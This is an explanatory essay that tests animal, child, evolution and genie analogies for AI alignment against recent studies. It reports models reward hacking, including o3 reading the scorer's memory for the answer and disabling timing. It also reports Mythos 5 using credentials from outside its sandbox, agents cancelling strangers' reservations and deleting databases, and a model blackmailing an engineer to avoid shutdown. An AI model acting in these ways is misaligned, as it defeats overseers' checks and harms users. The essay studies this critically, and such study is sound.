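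The acceleration may also continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, and Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Researchers might therefore be slow to notice a leap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

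### Whether good behaviour spreads with skill

Some researchers expect good behaviour to carry over further than skill, the reverse of Soares's prediction. They argue that people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. If an AI learns such preferences from people, the preferences could guide it in situations new to both the AI and those people.

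Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested whether good behaviour spreads across subjects. Samyani and Jozdien later tried to replicate this OpenAI study and got weaker results on most models. The OpenAI researchers had a language model generate realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. For comparison, they trained a second model from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power, but only on the usual data.

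The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating, safety and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter version, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health. That model beat the ordinary one on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, which test whether a model cheats, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where a higher score means less cheating, though much of the cheating remained.

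In a further control, a model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the conversations alone didn't cause the improvement. The improved model's good behaviour was also harder to undo. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model.

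This is good evidence that decent behaviour can spread from one subject to another, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. It doesn't test Soares's claim directly, because the two models had the same starting point and the same amount of training, so neither became much more capable than the other. Comparing successive models comes closer to testing it. OpenAI's models improved on the traits overall from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but they remained relatively weak on openness to correction, the trait Soares most expects to fail.

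Anthropic tested two Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The better model behaved much better, which counts against the idea that every gain in skill erodes good behaviour. But Mythos 5's 39% rate shows that skill doesn't automatically bring good behaviour. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so some of the improvement may be limited to tests.

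### Far stronger systems

Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected models to do better on tests of good behaviour before the turn, and that he wouldn't take this as evidence against his prediction. By that reasoning, the fact that nothing has gone badly wrong yet isn't evidence for it either. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though he couldn't specify them.

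Byrnes argues that tests on current models might mislead. He imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago, checked that they behaved as intended in Africa, and came back today. She would find contraceptives, video games and drugs that suppress appetite. Humans invented these after her tests, and their old drives then led to new behaviour. An AI that could invent technology would likewise put itself in situations that no developer had thought to test. Unlike the designer, developers can keep observing what they create, but how much this helps depends on whether people can still follow what the AI is doing.

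The prediction that good behaviour will collapse when abilities leap has therefore not been tested. A closer test would be to train a model to behave well, greatly increase its abilities without further training in good behaviour, and then check how much of the good behaviour remained. The reinforcement learning run for o3 was a little like this, since it aimed only at ability and made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed its grader rewarded. But nobody had first trained o3 to keep its promises, so the run can't show whether the effects of such training would have lasted.

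## Animals and children: learning from reward

Evolution changes a species over generations, but an animal also learns during its life, and trainers have long used food to shape what it learns. People have compared neural networks to trained animals, hand-reared animals and children. These comparisons have an advantage over most others because reinforcement learning took some of its methods from research on animals.

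### From puzzle boxes to prediction errors

In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described shutting cats in latched boxes with food visible outside. One cat improved gradually rather than through sudden insight, and by its 24th trial it pressed the latch within 6 seconds, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Psychologists call this operant conditioning, in which an action becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences.

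Later experiments showed that learning depends on surprise. In 1969 Leon Kamin described rats that had learned that a noise meant a shock. When he then played the noise and turned on a light before the same shock, they learned almost nothing about the light, because the noise had already told them what was coming. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula:

new *V* = *V* + α × (*r* − *V*)

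Here *V* is the reward an animal expects, *r* is the reward it gets, and α sets how fast it learns. The difference *r* − *V* is the reward prediction error. Suppose one pellet of food follows a bell on the first three trials but not on the fourth, and α is 0.5.

| Trial | Expected | Received | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
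| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.44 |

As an animal learns that a bell predicts food, it learns less from each pellet than from the one before. If an expected pellet doesn't come, the animal loses much of what it had learned. Once the bell predicts the food perfectly, the prediction error is zero, so the animal learns nothing about a light that is then added alongside the bell.

Temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning method from the 1980s, extends this formula to rewards that come later. It lets a program learn from changes in its own predictions before any reward arrives. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found a similar signal in monkeys. Cells that release dopamine fired when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue that predicted the juice and went quiet if the juice didn't come. A learning rule that computer scientists had adapted from psychology thus helped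 to explain dopamine.

Standard language model training includes a simple version of the same idea, in which the expectation is the model's average score across its attempts at a problem. *The New Associationism* (2026) also compares pre-training to classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another.

But a shared learning rule doesn't guarantee similar results. A retriever and a chimpanzee both learn from food rewards, but they grow into very different adults.

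### A dog experiment repeated on language models

In a 1960s experiment, psychologists gave pairs of dogs the same series of electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel, while its partner's panel did nothing. A day later, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had lacked control never learned to escape.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, repeated this design with pairs of copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A, and rarely for anything else. Its twin received the same rewards whatever it chose. Both copies then learned a new task. In all eight pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster, gaining about 4 percentage points more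 on average.

Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the twins without control, so having control had sped up learning more than lacking it had slowed learning. This matches the explanation psychologists now give for the dogs, that passivity is the default response to such shocks and the dogs with control learned to overcome it. In a second experiment, Schulz trained both copies on identical answers, so they differed only in whether the rewards depended on those answers. The copy with control still learned faster.

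As predicted, control over rewards sped up later learning in these small models. The cause may well be different, since a network has no passivity to overcome.

### Habits and the settings where they pay

A pigeon can learn to peck a key when a light is on and leave it alone when the light is off. This suggests that a model rewarded in one setting will form a habit tied to that setting, and OpenAI tested this by accident. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could select. A reward signal had been giving higher scores to answers with metaphors about such creatures.

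The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that answers in the Nerdy style made up only 2.5% of responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as an average response in other styles. The habit mostly stayed where it had been rewarded, but a third of the mentions appeared elsewhere. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI explains that later training can spread a stylistic habit once it has been rewarded. The prediction has held in part, but a rewarded habit is likely to spread somewhat beyond its original setting.

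Animals also pick up habits that bring no reward. In 1948 B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Most developed rituals, such as turning in circles, and Skinner thought each bird was repeating whatever it had been doing when the food came. He called this superstition. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, because it makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the wrong turns. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described this as "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. But a useless step will also appear in failed attempts, and training on those makes it less likely. Over many attempts the two effects should roughly cancel, unless the step tends to accompany success, as the compliments did in the example of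 trait hitchhiking.

### Working the trainer's rule

Some animals earn rewards in ways their trainers didn't intend. In 2003 the *Guardian* described Kelly, a dolphin at a marine institute in Mississippi, where trainers gave the dolphins fish in exchange for litter from their pool. Kelly hid paper under a rock, tore off one small piece at a time and traded each piece for a fish. This is an anecdote and not an experiment, but it seems clear that Kelly tore up the paper because a small piece earned as much fish as a large one.

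Language models do this too. In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra imagined a model that passes a programming test by writing code that handles only the cases in the test. Researchers have since found many models that cheat on such tests, so the prediction has held. This isn't evidence that animals are a better analogy than others, since a schoolchild or an employee might also exploit a badly written rule.

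The effect of punishment is harder to predict. In Cotra's example, the developer notices the cheating and penalises it, and the model then writes proper code. But if the model had also altered some financial records without anyone noticing, the training would have discouraged one kind of deception and rewarded another. The model might learn not to cheat, or to cheat only where people don't check, and its next program could look the same either way. The late version of o3 shows why this matters, because its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

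### When instinct returns

Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with Skinner, went into business training animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a series of failures that their theory could not explain.

Breland and Breland taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank in return for food. The pigs learned quickly and worked eagerly for weeks or months. Then they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet, and it didn't earn enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon with a similar task rubbed its coins together and wouldn't let go of them. Both animals were treating the coins as they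 naturally treat food, since pigs root for it and raccoons rub and wash what they catch. The Brelands called this instinctive drift and summarised it as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior".

They blamed the assumption that an animal comes to its trainer as a blank slate. If pre-training gives a language model something like instincts, those dispositions might return after post-training too. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found a partial counterpart, which they call elasticity. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, a stiff one for the huge pre-training dataset and a soft one for the much smaller dataset that teaches good behaviour. In their simplified theory, further training on something else changes the model's fit to each dataset so that

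size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for both

If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large, the model's fit to the good-behaviour data worsens about 1,000 times as much.

In one experiment, two small open models were trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. In separate tests, the initial decline was faster in larger models and in those with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that a model reverts most when the new examples are furthest from what it would have written.

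Ji and colleagues trained their models towards bad behaviour, whereas the pigs went back to rooting while the Brelands were still rewarding them for using the bank. Models can also return to good behaviour, as the misaligned GPT-4o did after a little retraining on secure code. So the prediction that early dispositions return has held in part, for models that receive further training. The stricter prediction, that they return despite steady rewards for something else, has not been tested. Gradient descent should make such a return less likely, because it can weaken any disposition that lowers the score, while food could not remove a pig's urge to root.

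### Whether a model has an inborn nature

Cotra's chimpanzee and lion cub analogies have the more alarming implication that a dangerous nature will survive a good upbringing and emerge in the adult. Geoffrey Hinton makes the same point with a cute tiger cub, as CBS News reported in 2025. Regardless of Barnett's objection to the choice of animal, these comparisons depend on the fact that wild animals inherit a temperament and mature.

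A language model could be said to have an inborn nature if some of its motives existed before post-training and survived it. Evidence for this includes the lasting effect of stories about well-behaved AIs in experiments by Tice and colleagues. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites other work in which behaviour from pre-training was harder to remove later than behaviour from post-training. It also describes a finding that reinforcement learning tends to change a model as little as the task allows. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether post-training mostly draws out existing abilities or creates new ones.

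A language model's early impulses differ from an animal's, however, because they come largely from human writing. Cotra pointed out that a chimpanzee probably understands objects much as we do but has impulses we don't share. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton called AI "a tiger cub that can already blackmail you", referring to a model that had threatened an engineer who was going to switch it off. He explained that the model had learned this from text on the internet. Blackmail is human behavior, so Hinton's example fits the persona account better than his tiger analogy.

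Developers can also change a model's nature, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their stories about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last 10% of training before post-training.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to maturing. A young chimpanzee grows stronger and changes in temperament on a schedule set largely by its genes, so it can become dangerous without any new lesson. A finished network's weights change only if someone trains it further. But even a network that has behaved well might surprise its developers when it gets an opportunity it never had before, such as access to more tools. Something similar happened with the Brelands' chickens, which learned to pull a loop that swung a bat on a toy baseball field. They did this reliably from a cage beside the field. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the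 birds ran onto the field and chased the ball everywhere, though nobody had ever rewarded them for that.

The prediction that some dispositions survive post-training has held in part. Nobody has tested whether a well-behaved model becomes dangerous once it is far more capable than people. The chimpanzee analogy gives little reason to expect this, because a network lacks what changes a chimpanzee as it grows up.

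### Karpathy's ghosts

*Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) rejects the comparison with animals. Karpathy was responding to Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, who wants to build systems that learn from experience throughout their lives and thinks that understanding a squirrel would bring us close to that goal. Karpathy's counterexample is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It can't have learned this by trial and error, so most of the ability must come from evolution.

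AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train networks on a vast supply of documents. Karpathy therefore calls pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a useful starting point. He thinks the result is more like a ghost than an animal, because it has no body or evolved drives and imitates what people have written.

In the interview, Patel objected that evolution can't pass on much knowledge. The human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly pass on a way of learning. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* similarly distinguishes the outer process of natural selection from the inner algorithm it produced in the brain. Karpathy replied that pre-training stores facts but also builds general machinery, including the ability to learn from examples in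 a prompt. He suspects that the stored facts get in the way, and he would like to remove many of them and keep the machinery.

Karpathy also said in October 2025 that models couldn't do an employee's work because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He found them bad at writing code unlike anything already on the internet. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who discussed the interview on his blog the next day, agreed about memory but thought that good coding agents already existed.

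Much of this list is now out of date. Models have since proved new theorems and taken on part of the research at AI companies, and some have operated computers well enough to break into another company's systems. They are still weak with images, as the questions about steaming coffee mugs showed. Karpathy's point about memory has held up best. He suggested that people seem to move some of the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, but a model's weights usually stay the same however many conversations it has. The model can keep notes and read them later, which helps but isn't the same as learning a skill.

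The ghost comparison doesn't depend on that list. It implies that a model's motives will be copies of human ones, and experiments on personas largely support this for models that have had little reinforcement learning. Karpathy thought further training might make the ghosts more like animals, and the rise in reward-seeking during o3's training is a small step in that direction.

### Raising a child

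Quintin Pope and others who are more optimistic prefer to compare training to a human childhood. A child learns its values in the surroundings where it will use them, and adults can correct it as it learns. Cotra is less optimistic but described the hope fairly. A child sometimes steals sweets unnoticed, but its parents catch it often enough that it comes to dislike deceiving people, and it still does as an adult who could easily get away with it. She proposed experiments to test how many grading mistakes this kind of training can tolerate, using graders that miss cheating once in 10,000 times or once in 100.

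The prediction that good early habits will spread has held in part. In OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, rewarding good conduct in conversations about health also made a model cheat less at programming. Inoculation prompting also supports the comparison with animals and children, because it showed that the reason for an action affects what the learner takes from it.

The comparison is much less accurate about how much experience learning takes. A child who hears 30,000 words a day hears about 110 million in ten years. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), Patel notes, or roughly 100,000 times as many words. *A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) argues that networks need more examples than any animal lives long enough to see, so animals must learn in some other way. A network that starts from random weights does need that many, but a child doesn't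 start from nothing. If pre-training is compared to evolution, a child's learning is more fairly compared with what a model learns afterwards, sometimes from only a hundred examples.

What a child finds rewarding is also largely innate. Parents can decide when to give praise or sweets, but they can't make pain pleasant or stop a child from wanting company. In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses everything that counts as reward. If the grader rewards the wrong behavior, only what the model picked up in pre-training can counteract the mistake, because the model has no hunger or affection as a child does. Developers therefore have more control than parents, but their mistakes are also more serious.

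The comparison fails most clearly on how quickly character can change. A teenager who picks up careless programming habits doesn't start recommending bank robbery, and nobody who studies old names for birds comes to believe it is the nineteenth century, but language models have made changes of this kind after quite brief training. Developers therefore have to test a model's character again after every round of training, even training unrelated to character, whereas parents can usually assume that a kind child will still be kind after a term of mathematics.

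## Genies: whether models take instructions too literally

A developer who chooses what a grader rewards is in much the same position as someone making a wish. If the wish leaves something out, whoever grants it may leave it out too. People have used stories about wishes that go wrong to warn about intelligent machines since at least 1949. That year the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control in animals and machines, cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" in an article he drafted for *The New York Times*, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*.

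In Jacobs's story, a dried paw grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and the company is offering £200 in consolation.

### What the warnings claimed

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Likewise, a machine that learned strategy from a war game might win on points even if the nation did not survive. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally.

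Wiener used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice to make a different point. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, can't remember the words that stop it, and nearly drowns. Wiener worried that machines would act faster than people could follow, so an owner who could turn one off might not learn in time that he should. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking back control.

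In 2007 Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, described an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until events turn out as its owner specified. The owner can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each its own chance of a reset. The probability of an outcome is then proportional to

ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

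In the story, the owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't accept English input, so the owner sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a passer-by will carry her 20 metres away, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion will throw her 200 metres. The Pump keeps one in 100 million of the futures in which she moves 20 metres, and one in 10,000 of those in which she moves 200 metres. Multiplying the chances gives 10⁻¹⁰ for the rescue and 10⁻⁹ for the explosion, so the explosion is now ten times as likely. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls out of a window instead. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

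Readers often took this to mean that an AI would not be intelligent enough to understand what people want. In a preface added in 2024, Yudkowsky called that a misrepresentation. The essay was about how complicated human values are, and therefore how much a powerful AI would have to *want*, regardless of what it could understand or predict.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) made a similar argument about goals written in computer code. He asked how a programmer could express a goal such as happiness as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible state of the world. He called one likely result perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves the stated goal in a way its makers didn't foresee and wouldn't want. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that has to make people smile and does it by altering their facial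 muscles. Bostrom expected such an AI might well understand that nobody meant this, but would do it anyway because its goal was what the code specified.

Stuart Russell's version is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell thinks it is a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed objective as though it were complete. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it.

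These writers worried mostly about objectives that people build into machines. None of them predicted that a very intelligent machine would misunderstand plain English. With today's systems, a wish can go wrong in three places, and the evidence differs for each.

| Where the wish goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The request a user types | An assistant that should fetch a cup of coffee brings a bag of raw beans |
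| The score a developer sets | The grader rewards passing tests, so the model learns to tamper with the tests |
| The motive the model ends up with | The model knows what people want and pursues something else |

### Requests

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan repeat a joke from a 1987 book on AI by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person can't find it, and is told that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The joke works because every request leaves nearly everything unsaid, and a competent listener fills in the rest.

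Language models are good at inferring what an instruction leaves unsaid. Their pre-training text contains many requests and replies, and predicting it well requires guessing what the asker meant. Post-training then rewards replies that people find helpful. OpenAI used human ratings to train an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights. The model stored less knowledge than the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, but it was much better at working out what people wanted, and OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred its answers.

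Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI risk analogies, wrote a year later that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. This was his impression from using it, but most users would probably agree. The popular picture of a machine that takes every word literally has proved wrong for ordinary requests to a chatbot.

The problem came back when companies gave models tools. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Another agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all the backups.

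Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, misreads the request. For example, it might change the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie does the intended task but harms whatever is in the way. The gym agent is a golem, since it correctly interpreted the request to book a class but missed or ignored a limit that no one had stated, because hardly anyone would think of breaking it.

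This helps explain how models could get better at language and still cause more trouble of this kind. A chatbot can only reply. An agent with a browser, passwords and a command line has many more ways to satisfy the same request, including many more that the user didn't mention. One reader of *AIs as Modern Genies* pointed out that Midas could have wished for only the rocks he touched to turn to gold. That wish would have been much safer, and the equivalent for an agent is access to one calendar instead of the whole computer.

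Initiative also helps make agents useful. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app, it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server to take measurements. He had asked for none of these steps, but it found the bug. The Chinese company Moonshot has warned that one of its recent models may show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions for its users.

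We can't tell from these anecdotes how often agents go wrong. Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring this with a "Genie coefficient", the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did, as a reasonable person would judge it. A test would put agents in a walled-off copy of a real system, with real tools, tempting shortcuts and some tasks that no one can complete honestly. It would exclude plain errors, such as getting the wrong quarter's sales figures, and cases where the agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions.

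Under the proposal, testers should weight each failure by the harm it would do. Suppose one agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, at a cost of $5 each, and another makes a single mistake that costs $10,000. The second looks 20 times as reliable but does 100 times as much damage. Testers should also measure whether the agent finishes its work, because one that refuses every task or asks endless questions would otherwise get a perfect score.

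EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes that such measures are lacking, arguing that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. Tests do exist for parts of the problem, such as cheating by coding agents. Schneier and Raghavan mention several, but complain that nothing ties them together. Until someone does that, the fairest verdict is that the prediction has held in part for agents, which seldom misread a request but sometimes overstep unstated limits.

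### Scores

In the best-known case of a faulty score, OpenAI trained a network in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players are supposed to finish a course quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The network found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, yet the network scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

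This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, and Wiener predicted almost exactly this with his war game more than fifty years earlier. The network in CoastRunners did not understand language and had no concept of a race. Nothing in its training indicated that the points stood for something else.

Language models do know such things, and they still exploit faulty scores. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of attempts on a large set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% on a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

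In one of those tasks, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it searched the scoring program's memory, found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism.

Developers can reduce this behaviour. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a company's report on a new model) that the model wrote code to fit only the tests about two-thirds less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sandbox violations fell even more between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. But the rates depend so much on the tasks, and on what counts as cheating, that figures from different testers can't be combined into a trend.

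The problem persists in stronger models. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent under test reached outside systems in pursuit of its task, and calls this genie behaviour.

### How hard the training pushes

The Outcome Pump turns out to be a fair model of one common form of reinforcement learning. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the version they started with. If training with such a penalty reached its ideal result, each answer would have a probability proportional to

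original probability × e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Like the Pump, this takes the ordinary probability of each outcome and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well the outcome meets the specification.

Suppose a task is so hard that every honest attempt fails and scores 0. Before training, the model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, and cheating scores 1. After training with β = 0.5, it cheats in about 0.7% of attempts, compared with about 96% with β = 0.1. The score has the same flaw in both cases, but training optimizes for it more strongly when β is lower.

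A language model has an advantage over the Pump in its original probabilities. Because it learned from human writing, it starts out strongly inclined to do things as a person would, and a solution like blowing up the building begins with a very low probability. The boat racer began with random weights and had no such inclination. So we should expect fewer bizarre solutions from language models than from the Pump or older game-playing networks, though this advantage should shrink as developers train harder against the same score. Real training never reaches the ideal result exactly, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect.

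Wiener's prediction about scores has held. Many other analogies would have suggested the same thing, including Kelly the dolphin and her torn-up litter, but Wiener made his prediction decades before there was a network to test it on.

### When a model knows the shortcut is unwanted

A model might exploit flaws in how it is scored because it fails to recognise that this goes against what the user intended. To check this, METR asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its behaviour had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten.

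This shows that o3 could recognise the problem when someone raised it. It is weaker evidence of what the model considered while working, because a question about intentions is likely to prompt a model to reconsider, and models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. The broken-promise test from the study of reward-seeking avoids this difficulty, because the restriction was explicit before the model started. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. Schneier and Raghavan mention another study in which models under pressure used tools they had been told not to use.

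A model can cheat without considering what people want. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may have learned a habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about its grader. They cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This figure doesn't measure cheating, since a model may notice its grader and still behave well.

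This distinction matters for the remedy. A reader of *AIs as Modern Genies* suggested telling the AI to avoid anything that no reasonable person would want. This would be useless with the Outcome Pump, because someone would have to define "reasonable person" in terms of distances and photographs. A language model already has the concept, so it can understand the instruction, which may well help if the model has overlooked something. The instruction will do less for a model that has a strong habit of skipping tests, or one that understands the limit but gives more weight to finishing the task.

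### Knowing and caring

Language models' success at understanding people set off a long argument about whether the earlier warnings had been wrong. It was mostly about Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned of AI catastrophe for many years. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) said explicitly that they had never expected AIs to be unable to understand human values, and made a narrower criticism.

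Barnett separates two ways someone can fail to carry out your wishes. Your instructions may not capture what you want, or the person may not want to follow them. For AI, the first problem amounts to finding a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Barnett argues that MIRI used to present both problems as hard. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Soares called Mickey Mouse's water-carrying broom in the film *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

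Barnett argued that by 2023 people could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and usually get a sensible answer. He thought it mattered that people could inspect the answer, because an AI that understood human values but kept silent or lied would be useless as a judge. He concluded that one of the two hard problems had turned out easier than MIRI expected, but left open whether the other, getting an AI to care about human values, was also hard.

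The usual reply is that the genie knows but doesn't care, a phrase from the title of an essay by Bensinger. Barnett seems right to read the essay as describing a genie that cares intensely about the goal its programmers gave it but not about what they meant by it, rather than one that is indifferent to orders. The programmers have to choose the goal early, when neither they nor the young AI can spell out what people value. By the time the AI understands, it already has a goal and no reason to replace it.

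That argument depends on a machine acquiring its goals before it understands human concepts well. Pre-training now gives a network a detailed grasp of those concepts before anyone trains it to pursue anything, so developers can use that grasp when they shape its goals. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to master language only shortly before they matched people at everything, which would have been too late to help. He quotes one of the three acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such good language abilities so early.

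Others on MIRI's side were less impressed. One recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than any other kind, and so was not surprised by GPT-4's answers. A reader pointed out that GPT-3 had already been out for more than a year by then, so most of the surprise would already have passed. Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". The term can mean what people say they value when asked, which GPT-4 reports quite well, or what they would value after far more knowledge and reflection than anyone has had, which it can't simply look up.

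Barnett has the stronger historical argument, in the sense that the part of the problem he describes did get easier. How reassuring this is depends on how large that part was. Soares has long held that most of the difficulty lies in pointing a powerful AI at any chosen goal. Anyone who agrees with him will think that progress on choosing the goal changes little.

A good judge can still be an unsafe target for training. A model that judges ordinary outcomes as well as a person may be wrong about strange ones, and a system under strong pressure to score well will tend to find the cases where the judge is wrong. KataGo played Go better than any person, but a program trained to search for its mistakes could beat it. Using GPT-4 as the grader would be a great improvement on measuring the distance to the centre of a building, but would not remove the problem Wiener described.

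Barnett himself predicted that AIs of the near future would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at "any other functionally similar tasks". He was surely right about the cauldron. The gym booking is a harder case, since the agent harmed other people while doing a simple errand, much as the broom did. But the broom failed because nobody had told it when to stop, whereas a model that cancels strangers' reservations could probably have explained why they would object.

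The claim that a machine can understand what people want and still do something else has partly held up. Models do this on some tasks, and learning to cheat can make them behave worse in other ways. But they also often do what people mean, and OpenAI's training in beneficial traits reduced cheating on tasks it had not covered, so developers have some influence over a model's goals as well as its knowledge. Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's stronger claim that a very powerful system would be unsafe unless it shared practically all of our values.

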